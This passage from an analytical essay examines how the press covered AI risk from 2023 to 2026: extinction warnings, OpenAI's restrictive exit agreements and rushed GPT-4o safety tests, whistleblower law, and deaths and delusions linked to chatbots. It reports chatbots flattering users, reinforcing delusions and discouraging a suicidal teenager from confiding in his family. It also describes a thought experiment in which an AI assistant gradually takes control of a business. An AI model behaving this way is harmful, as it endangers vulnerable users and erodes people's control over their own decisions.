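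Metz, the reporter on the story, interviewed Hinton at length at his home in Toronto. The article's evidence was Hinton's judgement, which he explained in some detail. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or further, but changed his mind because the systems had improved so much in five years. His most immediate worry was a flood of false images and text, followed by lost jobs and, only later, a threat to humanity.

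Metz also included a short account of how control might fail, which news stories of the time often left out. Hinton said that AI systems often learned unexpected behaviour from the data they analysed, and that this would become a problem as people let them write and run their own computer code. An expert could dispute that claim in detail, but Metz wrote only that many other experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, considered the threat hypothetical. He did not name any of them or give their reasons. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supplied a two-sentence statement about the company's responsible approach.

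Hinton objected to the story the same day. In a tweet that Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced, he complained that Metz implied he had left in order to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". Metz's account is mostly consistent with this, since it says Hinton left to speak freely about AI's risks. But Metz also reported that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit, which readers could easily take to mean that he left in order to criticise Google. Metz also reported Hinton's view that Google had been a careful steward until the previous year and was now racing to compete with Microsoft, which is a mild criticism of the company.

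### One sentence and 350 names

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit organisation, said in a 22-word statement on 30 May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people who worked in AI signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) covered the statement as news on the same day. This was an especially convenient information subsidy, since the Center had already persuaded the famous people to agree and reduced their views to one quotable sentence. Roose interviewed only Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director. Hendrycks said the statement was brief so that people who disagreed about the exact risks and remedies could sign it. He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had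 previously voiced their worries in private.

The statement was short, which made it easy to sign but left nothing in it to test. Its evidence was the list of signatories. Roose noted that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen", but he did not press Hendrycks on it in print. He quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from a Senate hearing earlier that month. He gave the sceptics one paragraph, again without naming them, for their argument that the technology was too immature to threaten anyone's existence and that biased and incorrect answers mattered more. He reported that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had not signed, but did not explain why.

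A named skeptic would have helped readers, because "some skeptics" could mean half the field or a handful of people. Readers could not tell from the three Times stories about the letter, Hinton and the statement whether most experts doubted the warnings in 2023. Other publications also reused quotations from the Times. The Los Angeles Times' article on the statement used a remark from Metz's interview with Hinton, and Columbia Journalism Review repeated what Hendrycks had told Roose.

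### Time's "End of Humanity" cover

Time's 12 June issue had "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters "a" and "i" glowing in the last word. Smaller type on the cover raised the question of how real the risk was. Earlier that year, the magazine had published a cover story on the AI arms race. The newsletter promoting it, Time's *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (2023), told subscribers to be at least as concerned as they were excited.

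Outside essayists wrote part of the June issue's material on AI. Hendrycks contributed *Survival of the Fittest* (Hendrycks, 2023), which asks readers to imagine a chief executive who acquires an AI assistant. The assistant starts by drafting emails, proves better at this than the staff, and gains control of the inbox. Each promotion makes sense for the business, and Hendrycks uses the example to argue that humanity is already on its way to giving up its dominance. The story explains a mechanism, unlike the Center's one-sentence statement, but it is a thought experiment and doesn't show how likely the outcome is. Time's *The AI Détente* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, also dealt with a more immediate danger, the spread of facial recognition and other surveillance tools from China to its client states.

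The hostile reaction began on Twitter before many people could have read the issue. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* quoted one user who called the cover dangerous and inaccurate, and another who recalled an old Time cover about the Y2K bug, a fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. These few anonymous remarks were about the image and headline. TheWrap itself judged that the cover was chiefly meant to grab attention and could seem like fearmongering. It also noted that Time's circulation had fallen to about 1.35 million in 2022, but said it was unclear whether the decline was related to its bold covers.

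### Four complaints about the coverage

Critics of the warnings argued that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to draw attention away from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of public information. Goudarzi (2023) quoted her in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A philosophical essay in Fortune (2023) argued that AI would not end the world but might gradually weaken people's ability to make their own judgements, as they handed over decisions about hiring and loans.

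There is little evidence that the press as a whole stopped covering present harms. Allaham and colleagues found that far more American articles mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harms than mentioned harms in the category that included loss of control, though their sample does not show what happened in May and June 2023. Time also published the Kenyan investigation and the "End of Humanity" cover less than five months apart. The complaint is stronger when it concerns single stories. Roose's article on the statement mentioned misinformation, job losses and bias, but it described nobody who had lost a job or suffered from a biased decision.

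Others suspected that the warnings served the companies. The Los Angeles Times asked in a headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Critics thought executives were making their products sound all-powerful while presenting themselves as responsible enough to handle them. The timing gave them some reason for suspicion, since Altman had met President Biden that month and had supported requiring government licences for makers of the largest models. Such a licence can be easier for a rich company to get than for a new competitor.

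This explanation fits the May statement better than the March letter. The letter had no support from executives of the major AI companies, and it asked them to stop work they were racing to finish. The explanation also fits Hinton poorly, since he had given up a job at one of those companies. A sincere warning can be good for business, so showing that Altman stood to gain would not settle whether he meant it. Roose told readers that the executives were in the "unusual position" of warning about technology they were hurrying to build, but he left readers to draw their own conclusion.

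The organisations behind the warnings also received little scrutiny. The second version of the Times story on the March letter, published within an hour or so of the first, said that some of the worried researchers and executives belonged to "a vast online community called rationalists or effective altruists". This was accurate enough, but the story did not say which signatories belonged to the community or who funded the Future of Life Institute. Roose described the Center for AI Safety only as a nonprofit and did not mention its funding, which the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called opaque. Roose did explain that the Center gathered signatures by first showing its statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that the statement then reached the laboratories.

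Reporters routinely ask who funds a campaign group when the subject is tobacco or oil, and they had the same reason to ask here. Readers would have learned how independent the various warnings were from one another, but much less about whether the warnings were right, especially as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner who signed, had reputations that did not depend on either organisation. Time could also have made the connection between the news and the opinion clearer. Hendrycks described the extinction statement in his essay as the work of "a broad coalition of AI experts", and he ran the group that released it.

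A reader who took the extinction warnings seriously could make the opposite complaint, that the press was still treating a grave danger as a curiosity. The Bing story was memorable mostly for the chatbot's declaration of love, and coverage of the pause letter centred on Musk. If hundreds of experts believed that a technology might kill everyone, it seems odd that editors assigned one reporter to summarise their one-sentence warning and then turned to other stories.

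In 2022 the Bulletin's editor in chief, John Mecklin, said that his magazine covered "the most important things first and most strongly", because if civilisation ends, other issues will not matter. That offers a standard for judging the accusation, although he did not make it himself. In an emailed interview for Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), a newsletter of 7 June, Mecklin was cautious about applying the rule to AI. He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and start regulating, but said scientists differed greatly over whether superintelligent machines would ever exist, and when. Although the Bulletin specialises in threats to civilisation, Goudarzi's article on the statement was short and reported a range of opinions.

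So even an editor who ranked dangers by size did not treat AI as an established danger. The Bulletin was divided. Its president and chief executive, Rachel Bronson, had signed the March letter and co-written an article in Newsweek that compared AI to the nuclear bomb. Jon Allsop and Mike Laws, who wrote the newsletter, went a little further than Mecklin. They suggested that because experts were debating whether AI threatened human existence, reporters might have to get used to covering it on those terms. Laws also asked Mecklin to name his favourite film about the end of the world. The question was light-hearted, but it rather supports the complaint about curiosity.

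### How long the attention lasted

The main burst of extinction warnings ran from the letter of 29 March to Time's issue of 12 June. In early July the Fortune essay already described May as the peak of the worry. This is weak evidence of a decline, because it is one writer's impression from only weeks after the statement. Vicsek and colleagues' count shows that the number of articles about AI surged in 2023, but it does not separate articles about extinction from those about product launches or homework.

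The peak in May fits Bennett's account of indexing fairly well. That month the heads of three AI companies met the president and vice-president, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go "quite wrong". Hinton and the Center also spoke out in May. Yudkowsky had been making his case for years without comparable attention, but by then powerful people were discussing the subject in public. ChatGPT had also put the technology in front of millions of readers, though, and with so many causes at once it is hard to say how much the officials contributed to the coverage.

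New events also kept the Kenyan story in the news, though on a smaller scale. In May 150 African workers voted to form a content moderators' union. Perrigo later profiled one of them, Richard Mathenge, who had labelled text for ChatGPT. In July Mathenge and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the outsourcing of such work.

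## 2024: OpenAI's staff agreements and hurried safety tests

When Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, OpenAI was already asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The public learned of this a year later from Vox, a news website smaller than The New York Times or The Washington Post. Those two papers then published their own stories about safety at OpenAI.

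### What departing employees had to sign

Like many young technology companies, OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, or part-ownership of the company. Equity vests over time, and employees assume that vested equity belongs to them, like salary they have already received. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so staff who want cash have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell.

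Vox obtained the exit papers, which worked like this:

1. A departing employee received an agreement with two promises, one to keep the company's information secret and one not to disparage it. Neither had an end date, and even admitting that the agreement existed broke it.
2. The employee had 60 days to sign a release or lose all vested equity. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer.
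3. In return for signing, the employee got nothing new, only permission to keep equity already earned.
4. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him different papers. These would have shut him out of future tender offers, leaving him with equity he could not sell.

The terms could hold back a safety story even if OpenAI never enforced them. A former employee who had seen something alarming risked losing a lot of money by describing it publicly. Since the employee could not mention the agreement either, a reporter who got no answer could not tell whether the person had nothing to say or had signed a contract.

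Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast AI progress for OpenAI, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He was prepared to lose his equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to say publicly what he was giving up.

### Vox's two stories

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. The next day it announced the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. Jan Leike, who had led the "superalignment" team with Sutskever, left too, and at first wrote only "I resigned". Their team had worked on the dangers of far more capable AI. People outside the company speculated about the reasons for the departures, and former employees said almost nothing.

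*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published on 17 May, explained the silence. Kelsey Piper had seen the agreement and had Kokotajlo's public statements and sources close to the company. After publication, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

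Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity allowed it to cancel a dismissed employee's holding "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company" and to decide who could sell. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his.

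Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman did know. Executives sign many papers without reading them closely, so his signature proves only that he had the chance to know. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. In a message to staff leaked to Vox, he admitted that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

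OpenAI conceded more after the second story. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from theirs, unless the promise had been mutual. It did not guarantee that everyone could take part in tender offers, though it said it expected former employees to remain eligible. The promise to keep company information secret was separate from these clauses.

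Piper's documents are strong evidence about the contracts but show very little about whether OpenAI's systems were dangerous. She also mixed her reporting with opinion, writing that the resignations "almost certainly" meant OpenAI was losing interest in safety work, which the exit papers could not establish. Another story about the safety team also appeared outside the large newspapers that week. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered computing power it had promised for work on the most dangerous kind of AI.

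### How late the story was

The table shows the lag to Piper's first story and to the Times's story of 4 June, which mentioned the agreements and credited Vox. Another large paper may have reported the news sooner, so the last column gives the maximum possible lag.

| Starting point | Date | Lag to Vox, 17 May 2024 | Lag to the Times, 4 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adopts the provision | 2019 | 4.4 to 5.4 years | 4.4 to 5.4 years |
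| Altman signs the equity papers | 10 April 2023 | 403 days | 421 days |
| William Saunders, a research engineer, leaves | February 2024 | 78 to 106 days | 96 to 124 days |
| Kokotajlo quits | April 2024 | 17 to 46 days | 35 to 64 days |
| OpenAI announces Sutskever's exit | 14 May 2024 | 3 days | 21 days |

The agreements had stayed secret since 2019. It would be unfair to blame reporters for most of that time, because few people outside the industry cared about OpenAI's contracts before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After that, reporters had a clear reason to ask why so few former employees spoke about the company, but another year and a half passed before anyone published the answer. Saunders's departure is only the earliest that the Times dated, and other safety staff had also left before Sutskever did.

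### The right to warn

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four still there signed anonymously. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies knew things about the risks that they had little duty to tell governments and none to tell the public, so employees had to be free to speak. They asked companies to accept four principles:

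- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through equity
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- a culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request was the boldest because it covered company secrets as well as opinions. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

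The Times covered the letter the same day in a story by Kevin Roose, which relied mostly on named sources, especially Kokotajlo and Saunders. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. He also made the more concrete claim that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing when it heard the chatbot was behaving strangely. Some OpenAI employees believed the test version used GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this when the story ran, saying the tests had used no OpenAI models.

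OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and had an anonymous hotline for staff. She announced no new policy, and OpenAI had already made its main concession on the agreements in May. Roose told readers that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement critics accused of promoting doomsday scenarios. He also disclosed that the Times was suing OpenAI over copyright.

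The technology newsletter Platformer objected in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signatories gave few details. The criticism is fair, given that their letter warned of human extinction, but one would expect few details from people who were still asking for permission to disclose them.

### One week of tests

The Washington Post reported on 12 July that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet the May launch date. The story, by Pranshu Verma and colleagues, also ran in the Sun Journal. The tests were part of a new protocol for catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously.

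Three people spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared retaliation, even though OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clauses seven weeks earlier. One said the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," the person said. The story cited no internal documents about the tests.

The Post also interviewed a member of the team responsible for the tests, who said a week was enough to complete them. His team had rehearsed beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and executives had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. But he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. Held denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

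The Post's story showed a rushed process, but no one in it claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the employees had expected it to pass. They complained that if the first test under a new protocol had to fit a launch date, a later test of a riskier model might have to as well. The Post gave anonymity to OpenAI's representative as well as to its critics, so readers could not judge how senior he was or how much he had to gain.

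### The complaint to the SEC

The next day The Washington Post (2024) reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The article's main document was a seven-page letter of 1 July to the SEC's chairman, which the paper obtained from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. The whistleblowers said OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to government whistleblower payments. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the agreements also threatened staff with prosecution under trade-secret laws.

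This was a different accusation from Piper's. A contract that stops former employees from criticising a company in public may be harsh but lawful, but the whistleblowers argued that federal law forbids companies from obstructing reports to regulators. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already changed its exit papers. The SEC did not comment. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, an Associated Press story, credited the Post with reporting the letter first. Grassley's office also gave the Associated Press a copy of the letter, so the senator was supplying the press with a ready-made story.

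Grassley (2024) used the Post's reporting in a letter to Altman on 1 August. He asked for the revised agreements, the number of requests staff had made to speak to federal authorities, and a list of any SEC investigations. He also misread the first story, writing that several employees had admitted that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Both words came from the company's representative, who had said he did not think the company had skirted the tests.

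### Why Vox came first

Piper had covered OpenAI since well before ChatGPT. She had interviewed Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, in 2019, and Vox's Future Perfect section, where she worked, had put Leike on its annual list of notable people. Employees who left because of safety worries would have known that she took those worries seriously. She also knew enough about technology companies to see that a threat to vested equity was extraordinary, while a reporter from another desk might have taken it for ordinary legal language. When one set of documents cited another as the source of OpenAI's authority, she read the second set too, including the signatures.

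This is a reasonable explanation, but Piper's sources have not said publicly why they chose her, and Roose and others at the large papers had also covered OpenAI for years. Dependence on sources also explains little in the Times's case, because the paper was suing OpenAI and had less goodwill to protect. Timing mattered too, since the resignations of Sutskever and Leike made the silence more noticeable and Piper published within three days.

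The large papers mostly added to Vox's two stories, which had already led OpenAI to change its exit agreements. Roose persuaded insiders to describe their worries under their own names. The Post shifted the subject from contracts to how OpenAI had tested a particular product, asked the White House about the company's promises, and brought in a senator with the power to demand records.

### Whistleblower law since 2024

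Employees who wanted to raise concerns in 2024 had little legal protection, because most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from federal employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues for extending that standard to AI companies.

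| Law | Whom it protects | Dangers it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | Substantial and specific | In force |
| California's SB 53 | AI company staff | "Catastrophic": more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI company staff | Substantial and specific | Pending in Congress |

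Sayidali and colleagues consider California's threshold too high, since an employee may notice a serious danger without being able to say how many people it could kill. They also point to a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other staff from speaking up.

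Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His office said the bill was needed because AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements, the subject of the 2024 stories, discouraged employees from speaking out. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, weeks after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, Grassley sought unanimous consent to pass the bill, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

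If it passes, the bill might not protect people like those behind the 2024 stories. Its supporters say it would protect reports made inside a company or to the government, but Piper's sources gave documents to a reporter. The employees who complained about the GPT-4o tests might also have struggled to name a specific danger, since they expected the model to pass. Still, a report to Congress can reach the public, as the Post's story about the SEC complaint showed.

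California's law may not survive in its present form. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI systems, was part of a package that would replace state frontier-safety laws with federal rules. After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new members take their seats in January will have to start again.

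## 2024 and 2025: deaths and delusions linked to chatbots

The employees who described OpenAI's rushed safety tests in 2024 could not point to anyone GPT-4o had harmed. A year later, reporters were writing about people who had died or broken down after long conversations with chatbots, and the reporters could often read those conversations. These stories described harm that had already happened, and the evidence was better than for any forecast, but it was still hard to prove that the chatbots were to blame.

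### The Belgian case

The first widely reported death of this kind was in Belgium. On 28 March 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported that a father of two in his thirties, who had become extremely anxious about climate change, had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow told La Libre anonymously, in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), that he would still be alive if he had never used the chatbot. The newspaper also read the chat logs. A Belgian minister called the case "a grave precedent that must be taken very seriously", according to Belga, the national news agency.

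The case received little US coverage. Vice reported it two days later, the website AlterNet shared Vice's report, and Fox News also covered the story. A month later, The Markup, a newsroom that covers the technology industry, included it in *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023). The New York Times and The Washington Post seem not to have covered it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists seven reports of the case from all countries.

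For US editors, the source was an anonymous widow, the story was in French, and few of their readers had heard of the app. The pause letter also came out the day after La Libre's story, so the case fits the complaint that warnings about future systems draw attention away from present harms. But a single death abroad might well have received little attention in any week.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

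Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people create and chat with fictional characters. His parents saw him withdrawing from them and his grades falling, and they found him a therapist. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned of his attachment to the chatbot only after his death, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

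Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character.AI in October. Kevin Roose, the columnist who had written about Bing's chatbot, told her son's story in the Times that week. *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (Roose, 2024) drew on the court papers, Sewell's journal and chat logs, and an interview with Garcia. Roose reported that Sewell knew the chatbot was not a person and that a notice above every chat reminded him that the characters made things up. A therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder earlier that year.

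Roose was unusually open about how the story had reached him, telling readers that Garcia was on "a news media tour timed with the filing of her lawsuit". He wrote that some critics saw such lawsuits as a moral panic or a way for lawyers to make money, that Sewell's experience might not be typical, and that he himself had mostly enjoyed making AI friends for a column earlier that year.

The story's one serious fault was that it named the means of death and reproduced part of the last conversation. Guidance on reporting suicide advises against such detail because it can lead vulnerable readers to imitate what they read. The story did give the number of the US crisis line, 988, which anyone thinking about suicide can call or text.

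Other outlets based their coverage on the complaint that opened the lawsuit. ABC News carried the Associated Press story as *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. The Washington Post's account, which ABA Journal ran as *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*, included the company's reply that it had added safety measures over the previous six months. A year after Roose's story, the Times returned to the case in a long magazine article, *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025). Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, a group that sues technology companies, republished the article on their website.

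### Users who lost touch with reality

In spring 2025 people began describing relatives who, after long sessions with ChatGPT, believed they had made a great discovery or woken a conscious machine. The subject moved from Reddit towards the large papers. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay from that summer, dates a Reddit thread about it to 29 April, a Rolling Stone story to 4 May and a story on the technology site Futurism to 10 June.

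Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at the Times, followed on 13 June with an article that also ran in The Star as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). It opened with Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. For the next week he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he changed his medication and cut himself off from friends and family.

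Hill's article opened by describing a time "before ChatGPT distorted Eugene Torres's sense of reality". The same day, the technology blogger Gruber (2025) objected that Hill had plenty of evidence that the chatbot fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them, noting that Torres already had prescriptions for sleep and anxiety and had raised the simulation theory himself. His objection to that sentence is fair, but he went too far in calling it obvious that Torres was already unwell. Plenty of people take such medicines without losing touch with reality, and Hill had reported that Torres and his mother knew of no mental illness in his past that might explain the episode. A chatbot can also do great damage by worsening a delusion it did not start.

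Hill's next long story on the subject drew on a much fuller record. In August she and Dylan Freedman analysed the transcript of three weeks of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who became convinced that he had found a mathematical formula of great importance. With a full transcript, a reader can see how the idea grew from one message to the next and what each side contributed. According to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), they also sought comment from Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Claude, a chatbot made by the rival company Anthropic. She said that in a long conversation a chatbot can struggle to recognise that it has wandered into absurdity.

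### Adam Raine and OpenAI's internal response

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His father searched his phone for an explanation and found that Adam had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August in what Hill described as the first known wrongful-death case against the company. Her Times story broke the news, and outlets such as 404 Media then based their reports on the complaint.

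In a story that the Oman Observer reprinted as *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, Hill reported that the chatbot repeatedly gave Adam crisis-line numbers and urged him to tell someone, but at important moments discouraged him from confiding in his family. PolitiFact later quoted from court records a 384-word reply in which the chatbot claimed to know him better than his brother did. OpenAI expressed sympathy and conceded that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions". Like Roose's story about Sewell, Hill's included details of the method that the guidance advises leaving out.

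In November the Times published its most thorough investigation of the subject. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They reconstructed how ChatGPT became so flattering:

1. In March 2025, after an update, Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.
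2. In April OpenAI tried out several new versions of GPT-4o on some of its users. People who had the version known internally as HH were more likely to come back every day.
3. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone said HH "felt off" because it flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.
4. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw it. It went back to the March version, which Altman himself described as too sycophantic.

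OpenAI's investigators were not looking for signs of distress in conversations at the time, though some staff had seen the problem coming. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, told the Times that the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested an earlier model with questions from vulnerable people and received some disturbing answers.

This reporting is much stronger than an account of one family's loss because it traced a change in the product to a decision, and the decision to a measure of how often people returned. But the employees' accounts do not show how many breakdowns the March and April updates caused.

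### Court filings as a source

The table gives the reporting lag and lawsuit date for each US case. In one of these cases, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old from Connecticut, killed his mother and himself. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him, according to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT became a confidant*.

| Case | First event | Lawsuit | First large-newspaper story | Lag from event |
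|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | Death, 28 February 2024 | October 2024 | Times, 23 October 2024 | 238 days |
| Delusional users | Reddit thread, 29 April 2025 | None at the time | Times, 13 June 2025 | 45 days |
| Adam Raine | Death, 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Times, 26 August 2025 | 137 days |
| Soelberg | Deaths, August 2025 | December 2025 | Journal, August 2025 | Under a month |

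Rolling Stone's story appeared five days after the Reddit thread, so the 45 days measure how far the Times was behind a magazine. In each of the two teenagers' cases, the story and the lawsuit came out in the same week. Both families needed time to discover the conversations and find lawyers, and no reporter could have known about the conversations until the families spoke. The 575 days between La Libre's story and Roose's are harder to excuse, because American newspapers could have used that time to ask what chatbots were saying to vulnerable users.

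A complaint removes several obstacles to coverage. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and the company has no reason to publish them, but a family can take them from a phone and its lawyers can quote them in a public document. The parents also put their names to the complaint, and its filing date gives editors a news peg. In most US states, the fair report privilege protects a newspaper from a libel claim if it fairly and accurately reports an allegation in a court document, even if the allegation turns out to be false. The privilege's limits vary, and some courts have not applied it to complaints on which no judge has yet acted.

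All this makes a lawsuit a very effective information subsidy. The lawyers pay to collect the evidence, arrange it into a story, and choose which excerpts to release and when. The Raines declined to give the Times the full transcript, so Hill had to rely on the parts that supported their case and on what they told her. A newspaper can report a complaint accurately and still give a one-sided picture of thousands of messages.

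A later case shows that a plaintiff can file a complaint without first proving its claims. James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had already dropped the criminal charges against her for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

Reporters could get evidence for the Brooks and Soelberg stories without waiting for a lawsuit. Brooks's transcript appeared in the Times three months before he sued. Soelberg's case involved a killing, which creates a police record at once, whereas newspapers report few suicides of private people.

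### Changes, laws and settlements

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default with GPT-5, which was less inclined to agree with users. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The company also introduced alerts for parents and began searching conversations for signs of self-harm. By October users were complaining that the safer chatbot was cold. Altman promised to let them choose a friendlier personality, and Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

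Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The following month, California passed a law that requires companies running companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and allows people harmed by a violation to sue. Character.AI announced that autumn that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The families' lawsuits and the press coverage came so close together that it is hard to say which did more to cause these changes.

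In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case and rejected Character.AI's argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Court papers showed on 7 January 2026 that the company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle her case and four others, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). Google had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and had hired its founders, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. The settlement terms stayed secret. The settlement spared the families a trial, but reporters would not hear witnesses questioned or read the internal documents a trial might have made public. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after struggling to make money, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion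 Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

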